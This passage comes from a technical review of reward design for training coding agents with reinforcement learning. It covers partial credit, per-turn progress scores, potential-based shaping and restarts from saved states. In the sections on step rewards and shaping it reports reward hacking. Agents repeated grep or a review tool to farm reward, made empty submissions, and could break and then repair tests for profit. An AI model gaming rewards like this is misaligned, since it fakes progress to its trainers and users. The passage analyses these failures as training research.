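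The evidence for Graph Credit as a reward is weaker. Of the 300 test tasks, the smaller model solved 27 before reinforcement learning, 29 after training with the all-or-nothing reward, 32 with the flat reward and 38 with the combined reward. The larger model solved 42 before reinforcement learning, 47 with the flat reward and 55 with the combined reward. Each result comes from one training run, so the combined reward's leads of six and eight tasks over the flat reward could be due to chance.

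Part of the difference may also come from the phases. Li and colleagues introduce them together with the combined reward and do not make clear whether the other rewards were used with them too. Without phases, the combined reward led to 35 solved tasks, only three more than the flat reward. A cleaner comparison removes only Graph Credit from the combined reward and rescales the other terms. This lowers the number of solved tasks from 38 to 33, which suggests that Graph Credit has a real but small benefit. Training with Graph Credit improves the Graph Credit score more than the number of solved tasks, partly because the model was trained on that same score.

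The all-or-nothing reward probably did so little because few groups were mixed. At a success rate of 9%, 53% of groups of eight would be mixed if all tasks were equally hard. If successes cluster as strongly as the rough estimate from SWE-Maintain suggests, the share would be about 12%. Partial credit gives nearly every group some differences in reward.

### Is the graph necessary?

Getting a gradient from more groups does not guarantee a better model. In *CodeLift*, Xu and colleagues also trained a model on single issues with a reward that balanced the pass rates of target and regression tests. The model scored 34.5% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than the one trained with their all-or-nothing reward. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning on programming problems but did not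 improve final performance. The flat reward's small lead in the WEAVE experiments could therefore reflect faster early learning and disappear with longer training.

How a reward weights the tests seems to matter more, and a trainer can improve the weights without a dependency graph. Xu and colleagues group tests that pass and fail on the same patches, so a hundred tests of one function count once. A group gets more weight if fewer distinct kinds of patch pass it, and tests that every patch passes get none. When they applied this only to the final patch, the model scored 35.8% on SWE-bench Verified. On the larger issues in the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, it scored 19.9%, compared with 16.5% for the all-or-nothing reward. This method avoids errors in the graph because it needs no test attribution, but it would still give phantom credit.

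Partial credit can help most when attempts fail narrowly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* examines the failures of Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark. The median failed attempt passed 86% of its target tests. In one case, the model met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After about 13,800 training rollouts with flat credit that drops to zero after any regression, the model's score on DeepSWE rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. No comparison run used an all-or-nothing reward, so the contribution of partial credit is unknown.

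The combined WEAVE reward penalizes regressions less heavily. An agent that breaks an old feature loses the 0.25 for solving the task and at most another 0.1, but keeps its partial credit. When Li and colleagues removed this small penalty, the regression rate rose from 1.8% to 4.7%.

### What merging the changes leaves out

In a WEAVE task, the agent knows every requirement from the start and submits one patch. The task is therefore not a chain, since the agent never has to build on code it wrote before it knew the later requirements.

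In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how much this changes the task. They presented the same 61 tasks to 12 models in three ways, always with the same final tests. When the requirements came in sequence, the agent kept its code and conversation from one stage to the next.

| How the agent received the requirements | Runs that met all requirements | Tokens per run | Tokens per success |
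|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% | 6.9 million | 17.0 million |
| One stage at a time | 51.6% | 12.1 million | 23.4 million |
| One stage at a time, with up to two rounds of failure reports per stage | 64.1% | 17.8 million | 27.8 million |

All 12 models did better when the requirements came one stage at a time, even though they had to build on their own code. Only the staged run succeeded in 130 model-task pairs, and only the run with all requirements at once succeeded in 47. Merging the stages therefore doesn't make the work easier. But the staged runs had advantages besides the order of the requests. They used 75% more tokens, and each new request left out anything that already worked, so the agent could infer something about its progress. More than half of the tasks also had only two stages, which left little time for damage to accumulate.

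For a trainer who only wants the final program to work, merging is better because each success takes 27% fewer tokens, but it limits what the agent can learn. Feng and colleagues examined 147 groups of later requirements and found that 85 brought a new direction or information that the agent could not have had earlier. If the code-search requests came all at once, the agent would know before writing its first line that it needed a parser and support for five more languages. It could choose a suitable design from the description, and would learn nothing from the reward about preparing for requests it has not seen.

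Merged tasks also give the agent less practice in maintaining finished work. In the runs with failure reports, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed once failed when they were tested again. Of the stages that failed at first, only 15.4% became fully correct within two rounds of reports. An agent can also break and repair its own code during a merged task, but the tests run only at the end, so the reward does not reflect when that happened.

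The size of this loss is hard to estimate. In *EVOCODE-BENCH*, Shen and colleagues found that most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single stages that started from a reference solution than on chains of their own code. Part of this gap arises because their chain score stops at the first failure. In SWE-Maintain's paired runs, which do not have this problem, the estimated loss from inherited code was 5.6 points, though over only three small stages.

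Graph Credit could also work on real chains. SWE-Milestone already has a dependency graph and a graded snapshot for every stage, so a trainer could cap each stage's score by the scores of the stages it depends on. An unrepaired early mistake would then affect only the stages that build on it, not every later stage as in SlopCodeBench's strict scoring. This would help most in chains with many independent branches. Where every stage depends on the one before, an early failure would still limit all the later scores.

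## SWE-MILE: rewarding progress within an episode

Under Graph Credit, all turns in an attempt still share one score. If an agent finds the cause of a bug and then writes a faulty fix, training discourages the correct diagnosis along with the fix. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by scoring the state of the work after every turn and rewarding each turn for the change in that score.

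### Scoring files and tests

The navigation score $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. The relevant files are typically those that the developers changed in their solution. Each file scores 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent reads its contents, and $\Phi^{\text{navi}}$ is the average over these files. A file keeps its highest score, so rereading it adds nothing.

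The verification score measures what the agent has repaired and broken:

$$\Phi^{\text{veri}} = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of target tests that now pass, and $b$ is the share of regression tests that now fail. The fixed penalty of 0.1 applies as soon as any regression test fails, so one broken test still matters among thousands. The total score and the reward for turn $t$ are

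$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,\Phi_t^{\text{navi}} + 0.2\,\Phi_t^{\text{veri}}, \qquad r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

A successful edit usually depends on earlier searching and reading, so each turn also gets a discounted share of later rewards. Its process credit is

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

with a further deduction of 0.25 if the agent formats a tool call wrongly. The trainer adds this credit to an outcome advantage, which is the rollout's final reward minus the average final reward of the other rollouts in its group.

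### A short example

Suppose a task has one relevant file, two target tests and 20 regression tests, and 4 of 16 rollouts succeed. Each success then has an outcome advantage of $1 - 3/15 = 0.8$. One successful rollout might go as follows.

| Turn | Score afterwards | Change in score | Process credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the file in a search | 0.010 | +0.010 | +0.048 | 0.85 |
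| Reads the file | 0.050 | +0.040 | +0.074 | 0.87 |
| Repairs the first target test | 0.150 | +0.100 | +0.118 | 0.92 |
| Repairs the second target test | 0.250 | +0.100 | +0.100 | 0.90 |
| Breaks a regression test while tidying up | 0.225 | −0.025 | −0.021 | 0.78 |
| Restores that test | 0.250 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 0.83 |

The outcome still has the largest effect, so training reinforces even the turn that broke a test, though less than the other turns. In a failed rollout from the same group, the outcome advantage is −0.27, and a turn that repaired one of the two tests would get about −0.17. Such a turn gets a positive advantage only when successes are rarer; with one success in 16, it would get about +0.03.

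For issue resolution, Cui and colleagues drop groups in which all rollouts have the same outcome. The scores therefore make credit assignment more precise within mixed groups, but they provide no training signal from groups in which every rollout fails, which are the main problem on long chains.

### Why rewarding changes prevents gaming

Rewards for progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour if it loses nothing when it undoes that progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles around its starting point because it received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away.

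Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called a potential. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They proved that adding $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind of added reward may change it unless more is known about the task. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards in an episode add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, the difference between the last state and the first. Breaking a test and repairing it returns the agent to the same potential, so the detour earns nothing.

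The guarantee also requires every final state to have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes for finite episodes. SWE-MILE keeps the final score, so the changes add up to as much as 0.25, which is in effect partial credit for the finished work. Most of it rewards passing tests, which is the goal, but 0.05 rewards reading the files that the developers changed, even if the agent could have fixed the bug elsewhere.

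The backward credit is a larger departure because it counts later changes at no more than 18% of their value. This makes deliberate breakage even less attractive, but it also penalizes temporary breakage that good work requires. Suppose the agent replaces the loop in the code-search tool with a parser. The first edit breaks all 20 regression tests, and another edit five turns later restores them. The score falls by 0.12 and then recovers, but the first edit still gets a process credit of about −0.106. If later changes counted in full, the loss and the recovery would cancel out.

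*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a similar example from a navigation task. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava ends the episode and brings an immediate extra reward of 0.5, while the best step forward brings at most 0.12. The extra rewards over the whole episode add up to the same total either way, but an agent that gives too much weight to the immediate reward could learn to step into the lava.

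When the agent writes a whole repository, Cui and colleagues score it by the number of passing tests and multiply each change in the score by 0.1. They clip the change per turn to between −6 and +3 tests, which means an agent can again gain reward by breaking tests and then repairing them. An agent that breaks 12 tests in one edit loses 0.6, but it gets 1.2 if it then repairs them three at a time. An edit that makes 30 tests pass also gets no more reward than one that makes three pass, so an agent would get more reward by splitting the work into small edits. Cui and colleagues report no such behavior, and their trained agent used fewer turns than the untrained one, which suggests that it did not learn these tricks, though it could with longer training.

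*TACO* (2026), which uses similar differences to train agents to use tools, therefore uses the 1999 theorem to argue for its design but claims no guarantee for the whole training method.

### The cost of testing every edit

To calculate these rewards, the trainer has to run the tests after every edit. Cui and colleagues avoid delaying the agent by giving each rollout a second sandbox, which repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent continues in the first. Over 9,600 rollouts on single issues, the agent waited an average of only 2.07 seconds for the tests to finish.

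The testing still uses processor time. Each rollout had about four rounds of testing, at roughly nine seconds each including the repeated edits. That came to 36 seconds, while the model spent 327 seconds generating text. The sandboxes ran on processors and memory that would otherwise have been idle on the training machines, but a trainer who rents sandboxes would need twice as many.

Testing whole repositories takes far longer. Each round of tests took 309 seconds and each rollout had about 27 rounds, so 29 minutes of work by the agent required 2.3 hours of testing. Cui and colleagues used four extra sandboxes per rollout and let the testing continue after the agent had finished. The tests had caught up in only 35% of rollouts when the agent stopped, but in 96% by the end of the batch.

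### Gains and ablations

For issue resolution, Cui and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,952 Python tasks. The table compares SWE-MILE with GRPO, SWE-TRACE, and versions of SWE-MILE that each lack one part. In SWE-TRACE, a language model judges the agent's work against a list of criteria. Each result is an average over four attempts per issue.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns on Verified |
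|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117.3 |
| SWE-MILE without either score | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE without the verification score | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE without the navigation score | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94.4 |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

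The method's effect is best measured against the version that lacks both scores. Adding them raises results by 4.4 points on one benchmark and 4.6 on the other, and the agent needs 29% fewer turns. The verification score contributes more than the navigation score. Cui and colleagues report no repeated training runs and chose the best checkpoint of each run, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence of a real difference.

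A difference in the outcome reward may explain some of the reduction in turns. Among rollouts that passed the tests but hit the turn or context limit, SWE-MILE gave lower rewards to those that had first passed earlier, which penalizes continuing after the work is done. The version without the scores gave all such rollouts 0.6.

On whole-repository tasks, a 35-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 on Doc2Repo after training with SWE-MILE and 51.3 after GRPO. On NL2Repo-Bench, the scores were 33.1 and 28.0. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for single issues because Doc2Repo has only 50 tasks and there were no ablations on whole-repository work. The weights also need careful tuning, since raising them in the issue experiments helped at first and then hurt, especially for the verification score.

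### Step rewards that agents can farm

Earlier methods often gave step rewards for correct procedure instead of progress. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that received 0.1 for a correctly formatted message, 0.1 for a tool call that ran without an error, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool. The outcome reward was 10 for solving the issue, 0 for a wrong fix, −1 for submitting no change and −2 for never submitting.

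With a plain sum of these rewards, the share of runs that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% in 100 updates. The agent had learned to repeat the text-search command `grep` until it ran out of turns. With a limit of 15 turns, this could earn $15 \times 0.4 - 2 = 4$, while five turns of real work that ended in a wrong fix could earn only 2. The model hardly ever solved an issue, so the reward of 10 had little influence.

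Their solution, gated reward accumulation, counts the step rewards only if the agent submits a change. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 updates, but only 22.4% of runs changed any code before submitting. About 71% therefore made empty submissions, and the share of resolved issues stayed at 0.2%. The gate stopped the collapse, but the model learned almost nothing about fixing bugs from the step rewards. Cui and colleagues also tried the method on their stronger model, where it scored 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 34.1% on SWE-bench Pro, about the same as GRPO.

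A much smaller bonus can cause the same problem. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that makes slides earned 0.01 for each successful step and ended up calling only a review tool, which always reported success. Weak regularization, which lets the model drift far from its starting point, also contributed. In SWE-MILE, repeating a search or a review would earn nothing because it would not change the score.

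### T1: a detailed reward at the end

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, use what they call a dense process reward to train a 122-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks, but the agent receives it only once, when the episode ends. The reward is

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of individual checks that pass. They chose a count over a share so that passing 10 of 20 checks on a large task earns more than passing 2 of 4 on a small one. The median task has four checks, so solving it completely earns 0.2, less than half-finishing a large one.

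T1 relies on a critic to distinguish between turns, because the reward itself does not identify which turn made a check pass.

T1 scored 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 47.2%, but it also used different tasks and a weaker starting model, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the detailed reward. Another run used the main run's tasks and detailed reward, but with GRPO instead of a critic. It scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates, while the main run reached 56.2% after 10. This favors the critic, though 20 updates are too few to show what GRPO could eventually achieve.

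Rewarding the number of checks passed also encourages the agent to continue as long as it might pass another. In evaluation, T1 used 94.4 turns per task, three times as many as before reinforcement learning. In earlier experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably.

### Would the scores work on a chain?

Within one stage, the verification score would work much as it does on a single issue, because the trainer has that stage's tests. The navigation score is less suitable because, by the third stage, the agent may have organized its code differently from the developers, and in SlopCodeBench it creates all the files itself. Removing this score lowered performance on single issues by less than two points, so a trainer could probably do without it.

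When a new request starts a stage, its target tests fail, and the score drops through no fault of the agent. If the trainer ignores that drop and starts a new score, inherited failures join the tests to be repaired, which gives the agent a reason to fix them. But in whole-chain training, this also lets the agent gain reward by breaking a test in one stage and repairing it in the next. Breaking one of 20 regression tests at the end of a stage lowers the reward by 0.025. If the next stage has two target tests that the agent cannot pass, repairing the old fault adds $0.2/3 \approx 0.067$. The theorem does not rule this out, because the classical guarantee covers only a potential that stays fixed over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A single score for all the tests of the chain would remove this incentive.

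Scores for progress also help only if some rollouts get further than others. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found that such a score sped up training on mathematical proofs, where the model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 updates instead of 7.0. In software repair, the score gave no signal early in training because no rollout passed any of the hidden tests. The Dubbo stages in SWE-Milestone would have a related problem, because they have so few target tests that there is rarely any partial progress to reward.

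Penalties for regressions should carry over better because the trainer has all the earlier tests and can link a new failure to the edit that caused it. Li and Shi found that penalizing destructive commands reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode without a clear change in task success. They also found that a penalty without an outcome reward teaches the agent to do nothing, so the reward for completing the new request is still needed.

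Neither score can identify a first-stage design that will make later stages easier. The trainer could run the tests of future stages on the first version of the code-search tool, but the hardcoded loop and the extensible interface would both fail the JavaScript tests. The advantage of the extensible interface appears only once the agent works on the second request, and very little backward credit from that work reaches the first-stage design. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 135 turns per stage on SWE-Milestone. Over 135 turns, the credit shrinks to $0.2 \times 0.9^{135}$, or about a ten-millionth of the later reward.

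Counting later changes in full, without the discount, would preserve the link. But the credit for an early turn would then equal the final score minus the score before that turn, which brings back the noise of a whole-chain reward. The trainer would have to average out that noise, for example by rerunning the later stages from a saved copy of the early code.

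## SPROUT: restarting failed episodes from saved states

An agent can work correctly for hours and then lose the whole reward through one bad edit. Ordinary training discards the good work along with the mistake and starts the next attempt from the beginning. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's state after every turn, so that a new attempt can resume partway through a failed one. It uses these resumed attempts to find solutions and to build training groups.

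### Restoring the disk and the conversation together

The conversation records what a coding agent has done, but the results are on the disk. Suppose the agent installs a parser library for the code-search tool at turn 20, edits several files and makes a fatal mistake at turn 60. If the trainer rewinds the conversation to turn 50 but provides a fresh disk, the agent will call functions it wrote earlier that no longer exist. Restoring the project folder brings back the edits, but probably not the library, which is usually stored elsewhere on the disk.

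Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested this with a task that stored part of its progress in a database outside the project. Agents finished the task in four of five attempts when they started from a complete copy of the machine, and in none of five when only the code changes were restored. Graviet works for the sandbox company Daytona. He and Shah designed the task to need the database, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

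When the machine is restored without the conversation, the new agent has to work out what the previous one did. In the main experiment, agents restarted this way solved 6 of 25 cases, while fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens solved 17. In one case, the new agent used about 190,000 tokens, although a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. The missing conversation was only one reason for the worse results, because the restarted agents also had small token budgets and often inherited a wrong solution.

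Rerunning the recorded commands would avoid saving the disk, but it is unreliable. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) could exactly reproduce only 70 of 94 runs this way.

In SPROUT, each attempt runs in its own small virtual machine. After every turn, the system saves the parts of the disk that changed and the conversation so far. It does not save the machine's memory, so the agent is not allowed to leave programs running in the background. Leaving out memory keeps the saved states small enough to make after every turn, but it would be a problem for tasks that need a server to keep running.

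### Reading the failure and writing the next step

When an attempt fails, the same model that made it reads the transcript and the output of the hidden tests. It explains the failure, chooses a turn to resume from and writes the agent's next turn, which contains reasoning and one or more commands. SPROUT runs those commands on the restored disk, and the agent then continues without further help. For each failed task, SPROUT tries up to four continuations and, if none passes, up to three more based on what went wrong.

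Liu and colleagues also considered giving the agent a hint in a user message, but the agent tended to recite such hints or quote test names from them. If the trainer removed the hint from the training text, the agent's replies to it remained without any visible cause. A turn written in the agent's own voice avoids this.

The table gives results on the 113 tasks of the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Four independent attempts | SPROUT | Tokens, four attempts | Tokens, SPROUT |
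|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 1,409 million | 652 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 8,673 million | 4,123 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 7,487 million | 3,897 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 6,109 million | 2,538 million |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 4,614 million | 1,492 million |

The token comparison favors SPROUT because it stops once a task is solved, while the baseline makes four independent attempts at every task. If the baseline had also stopped at the first success, GPT 5.6 Luna would have used between about 780 and 960 million tokens, assuming that unsolved tasks use as many tokens as the average task. SPROUT would still use fewer tokens, but the reduction would be much less than half. SPROUT also uses the hidden tests' output, which is not available to the independent attempts.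 Its success rates therefore measure how well it finds solutions for training, and an agent working without the tests would do worse.

### Saved computation or added information?

SPROUT saves computation by reusing earlier turns, and it adds information from the tests. Liu and colleagues tested GPT 5.6 Luna with parts of the method removed, which helps to separate these two effects. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. Its first row comes from their experiment on the number of continuations, and the other SPROUT runs appear to start from the same first attempts.

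| What followed a failed first attempt | Continuations in total | Tasks solved, of 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 52 |
| Resuming without a written step | 183 | 56 (49.6%) |
| Resuming with a written step, but without test details | 153 | 60 (53.1%) |
| One full SPROUT continuation per failed task | 61 | 77 (68.1%) |
| Full SPROUT | 325 | 97 (85.8%) |

The reduced versions tried fewer continuations than the full method, which exaggerates the gap between them. But one continuation per task with both the written step and the test details solved far more tasks than three continuations without the written step, so the number of continuations does not explain most of the gap.

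Resuming failed episodes saved computation but, by itself, recovered few tasks. Three resumed attempts per failed task recovered about 4 of the 61 tasks, whereas three more independent attempts brought the total solved to 77, a gain of about 25. The resumed attempts used 210 million tokens, and fresh attempts at the same 61 tasks would have used roughly 570 million. Starting over used fewer tokens per recovered task, probably because a resumed agent still has the conversation in which it adopted the wrong idea.

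Finding where a run went wrong is also hard. Shen and colleagues restarted failed runs from many steps and measured how often the agent still succeeded. They then asked four language models to read the transcripts and name the first mistake. The models named the step where the chance of success fell most in only 7 of 188 answers, and at about two-thirds of the steps they named, it did not fall at all. SPROUT's reviewer also has the test output, and it only needs to find a point from which the step it writes can work, which need not be the first mistake.

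New information from each failure also seems to help. With at most eight continuations per task, planning all eight after one review solved 76.1% of tasks. Planning one at a time, with a new review after each failure, solved 91.2% and used fewer tokens, but continuations planned this way can't run in parallel.

Restarting from a saved state can still help once the agent knows what went wrong. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, trained agents to reflect on a failure and retry from the turn where they thought they had gone wrong. Within three attempts, the agents solved 78.1% of Minesweeper games, compared with 61.5% when they retried from the beginning. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the figures were 94.5% and 86.7%. SPROUT wasn't compared with starting over with the same advice, so its results can't show how much the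 saved state adds on coding tasks.

### Two full runs and three continuations of each

Each training group contains two full runs and three continuations of each, for eight rollouts in total. If at least one full run passes, the reviewer chooses one restart point in each run, and the continuations start there without a written step. SPROUT calculates advantages over all eight rewards as in ordinary GRPO, but a continuation trains the model only on the turns after its restart point.

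If both full runs fail, the model reads the test output and writes a corrective step for each continuation. The advantages then differ:

$$A = \begin{cases} R & \text{for a continuation,} \\ (R-\bar R)/\sigma & \text{for a full run.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the rollout's reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all eight rollouts. If one continuation of each full run passes, that continuation gets an advantage of 1 instead of the 1.73 under ordinary GRPO. Each failed continuation gets 0 instead of −0.58, and each full run gets −0.58 under both methods.

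The first successful continuation of a failed run also trains the model on the turns it inherited from that run. In the example, those turns are weighted −0.58 in the failed run and +1 in the successful one, while the failed run's turns after the restart point are weighted only −0.58. This roughly reinforces the good start and discourages the bad ending, though the trainer also averages over the length of each rollout, which changes the exact weights. If all eight rollouts fail, the group still produces no gradient.

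Groups with a successful full run compare continuations that started from different states, which is the problem *Memory-R2* addresses. If one full run and its continuations pass while the other run and its continuations all fail, every passing continuation gets +1, even if it had almost nothing left to do. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing only continuations that share a starting state. This removes the variance between starting states, just as comparing rollouts of one task removes the variance between tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 29.8% with this method and 24.0% with GRPO. Saving a state took 1.9 seconds, while an average rollout took 182 seconds. However, the coding episodes had at most 25 tool calls, far fewer than a chain would need.

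### Training on steps the agent would not have chosen

On-policy training uses actions that the model chose with the same information it will have later. SPROUT departs from this when both full runs fail. Let $h$ be the conversation up to the restart point and $d$ the advice that the model derived from the test output. The model writes the next step $a$ with both in view, but the trainer removes $d$ before the update and calculates the usual correction as if it had never been there:

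$$a \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot\mid h, d), \qquad w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a\mid h)}$$

A proper correction would need $d$ in the denominator. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe the update as teaching the agent to imitate a version of itself that has more information.

How useful this is depends on whether the agent could have found the step without the advice. In the third code-search stage, for instance, the request shows the sorting rule only through an example. After reading the failed test, the model could write a step that sorts the records correctly. Rewarding that step might teach the agent to study examples more closely, or it might teach it to guess. A judge rejects steps that mention hidden tests or other attempts, which removes the obvious leaks, but a step can still pass when the conversation gives no good reason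 for it.

### Results for Qwen3.8-27B

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 single issues, chosen for the length of the developers' patches. Standard GRPO used the same issues and settings, with eight independent rollouts per issue.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | DeepSWE benchmark of 2026 (113 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
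| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

Training with standard GRPO lowered the model's score on two of the three benchmarks. The drop on DeepSWE is only four tasks and could be chance, but the drop on Terminal-Bench is nine tasks out of 89. The model may have specialized in repairing issues, while Terminal-Bench contains more varied command-line work. Unsuitable settings could also be the cause.

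GRPO's decline inflates SPROUT's lead on Terminal-Bench. Of the 24.7 points, 10.1 come from GRPO falling below the untrained model and 14.6 from SPROUT improving on it. On DeepSWE, SPROUT solved only four more tasks than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They removed parts of the method only when searching for solutions, not in training, so it is unclear whether the trained model benefited more from the written steps or from more groups with a usable gradient.

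The shorter training steps are a clearer benefit. Continuations inherit their early turns, so the model generates less. SPROUT also starts one extra continuation per full run and cancels the slowest, which saves more time but favors fast solutions.

### FC-SWE: retrying from a clean repository

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discards the state of a failed attempt and restarts the agent from the original repository, with the failed patch and the test output in the prompt. That text stays in the prompt during the training update, so the model learns from its actions with the same information it had when it chose them.

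Liufu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight first attempts per issue and one retry after each failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 41.7% of issues at the first attempt and 52.8% within two, compared with 38.9% and 48.5% for the same model trained with standard GRPO. The first-attempt gain matters more in ordinary use, where an agent can't see the hidden tests. Training with retries but without showing the model its failed patch and the test output gave 40.4% and 47.9%, so most of the second-attempt gain came from that information. FC-SWE ran up to twice as many rollouts per update as GRPO, and the comparison did not match training compute.

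The models had to learn to use the feedback. The untrained model solved 11.6% of its failed issues when it retried with feedback and 13.7% when it retried without it. After FC-SWE training, it solved 19.0% with feedback and 17.0% without. A small model may therefore need training before test output helps it as much as it helped the larger models in SPROUT.

In FC-SWE, each attempt keeps its own reward, so a successful retry doesn't change the reward for the earlier failure. Giving both attempts the final reward lowered the share of issues solved within two attempts from 54.8% to 51.8% in a single evaluation. That makes sense because the retry discards the first patch. In a chain, though, later stages build on earlier code, so an early stage can deserve some credit for a later success.

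### Using saved states to score single steps

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses saved states to judge the original run instead of replacing it. At up to four steps of each run, the trainer restores the state, has the agent take a different action and lets it continue to the end. The advantage of the original step is

$$A_t = R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{alternative}}$$

If the original run fails and the alternative passes, the step gets −1. All other steps keep their ordinary advantage. Unlike SWE-MILE's scoring, this method requires no tests before the end of the run.

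Comparing an action with only one alternative is noisy, though. If the agent would pass half the time whichever action it took, the two results would still differ half the time, and the step would then get +1 or −1 even though it made no difference.

For the same number of original runs, SPROUT used 321 GPU-hours and GRPO used 188. SPROUT still did better when both trained for about 40 hours on the same hardware, reaching 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified against GRPO's 36.7%. In a shorter experiment with equal compute, using the alternatives to score the original steps gave 36.2%, training on an alternative whenever it did better gave 34.4%, and GRPO reached 33.3%. SPROUT's advantage disappeared when the overhead of saving, restoring and rerunning rose to somewhere between two and four times its actual level.

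### Restarting between the stages of a chain

SPROUT, FC-SWE and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* all trained on single issues, so nobody has yet tested them on chains, but the boundaries between stages look like natural restart points. Each stage has its own tests, so the trainer can find the last sound state without asking a model to guess where the run went wrong. If every stage starts a fresh session, as in SlopCodeBench, the project folder holds all the progress and there is no conversation to restore. The trainer also needs to save only a few states per chain instead of one per turn.

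Restarts could provide many more useful groups from the same compute. Suppose a chain has six stages and the agent passes each one half the time. The trainer runs eight attempts at the first stage, saves one that passes, runs eight attempts at the second stage from there, and so on. This takes 48 stage-runs and produces six groups, each with a 99.2% chance of containing both passes and failures. With an all-or-nothing reward for complete chains, the same 48 stage-runs produce one group, with an 11.8% chance of containing both.

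Saving the state at stage boundaries would also preserve the work from earlier stages when a sandbox fails. *Belayer* (2026) already recovers from such failures by restoring the files, running programs and conversation from the same point.

These restarts would save less compute when testing early design choices, because judging those choices still requires running the later stages. In the five-stage code-search chain, each continuation from a saved first version takes four stage-runs, so restarting saves a fifth of the compute. Restarting before the last stage saves four-fifths, but the design is fixed by then.

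SPROUT's written steps could also rely on information that the agent doesn't have yet. If the agent fails at the third code-search request, a reviewer that has read this request could return to the first stage and write a step that adds a parser. At that stage, the agent has been asked only for text search in Python files, so training would reward a choice that its instructions did not justify. Over many chains, this might teach agents either to prepare for likely changes or to build features that nobody will ask for.

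## LOOP and CANOPY: training on the final outcome alone

Partial credit, step rewards and corrective steps give the trainer more to learn from, but each can introduce errors. A dependency graph can contain false links, and an agent can raise a badly designed progress score without getting closer to finishing the task. A reward for the final outcome avoids these problems and covers every early choice without requiring anyone to decide which ones mattered. But successes may be too rare to learn from. Two systems trained on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, provide the best evidence that running enough attempts can overcome this problem.

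### A task in AppWorld

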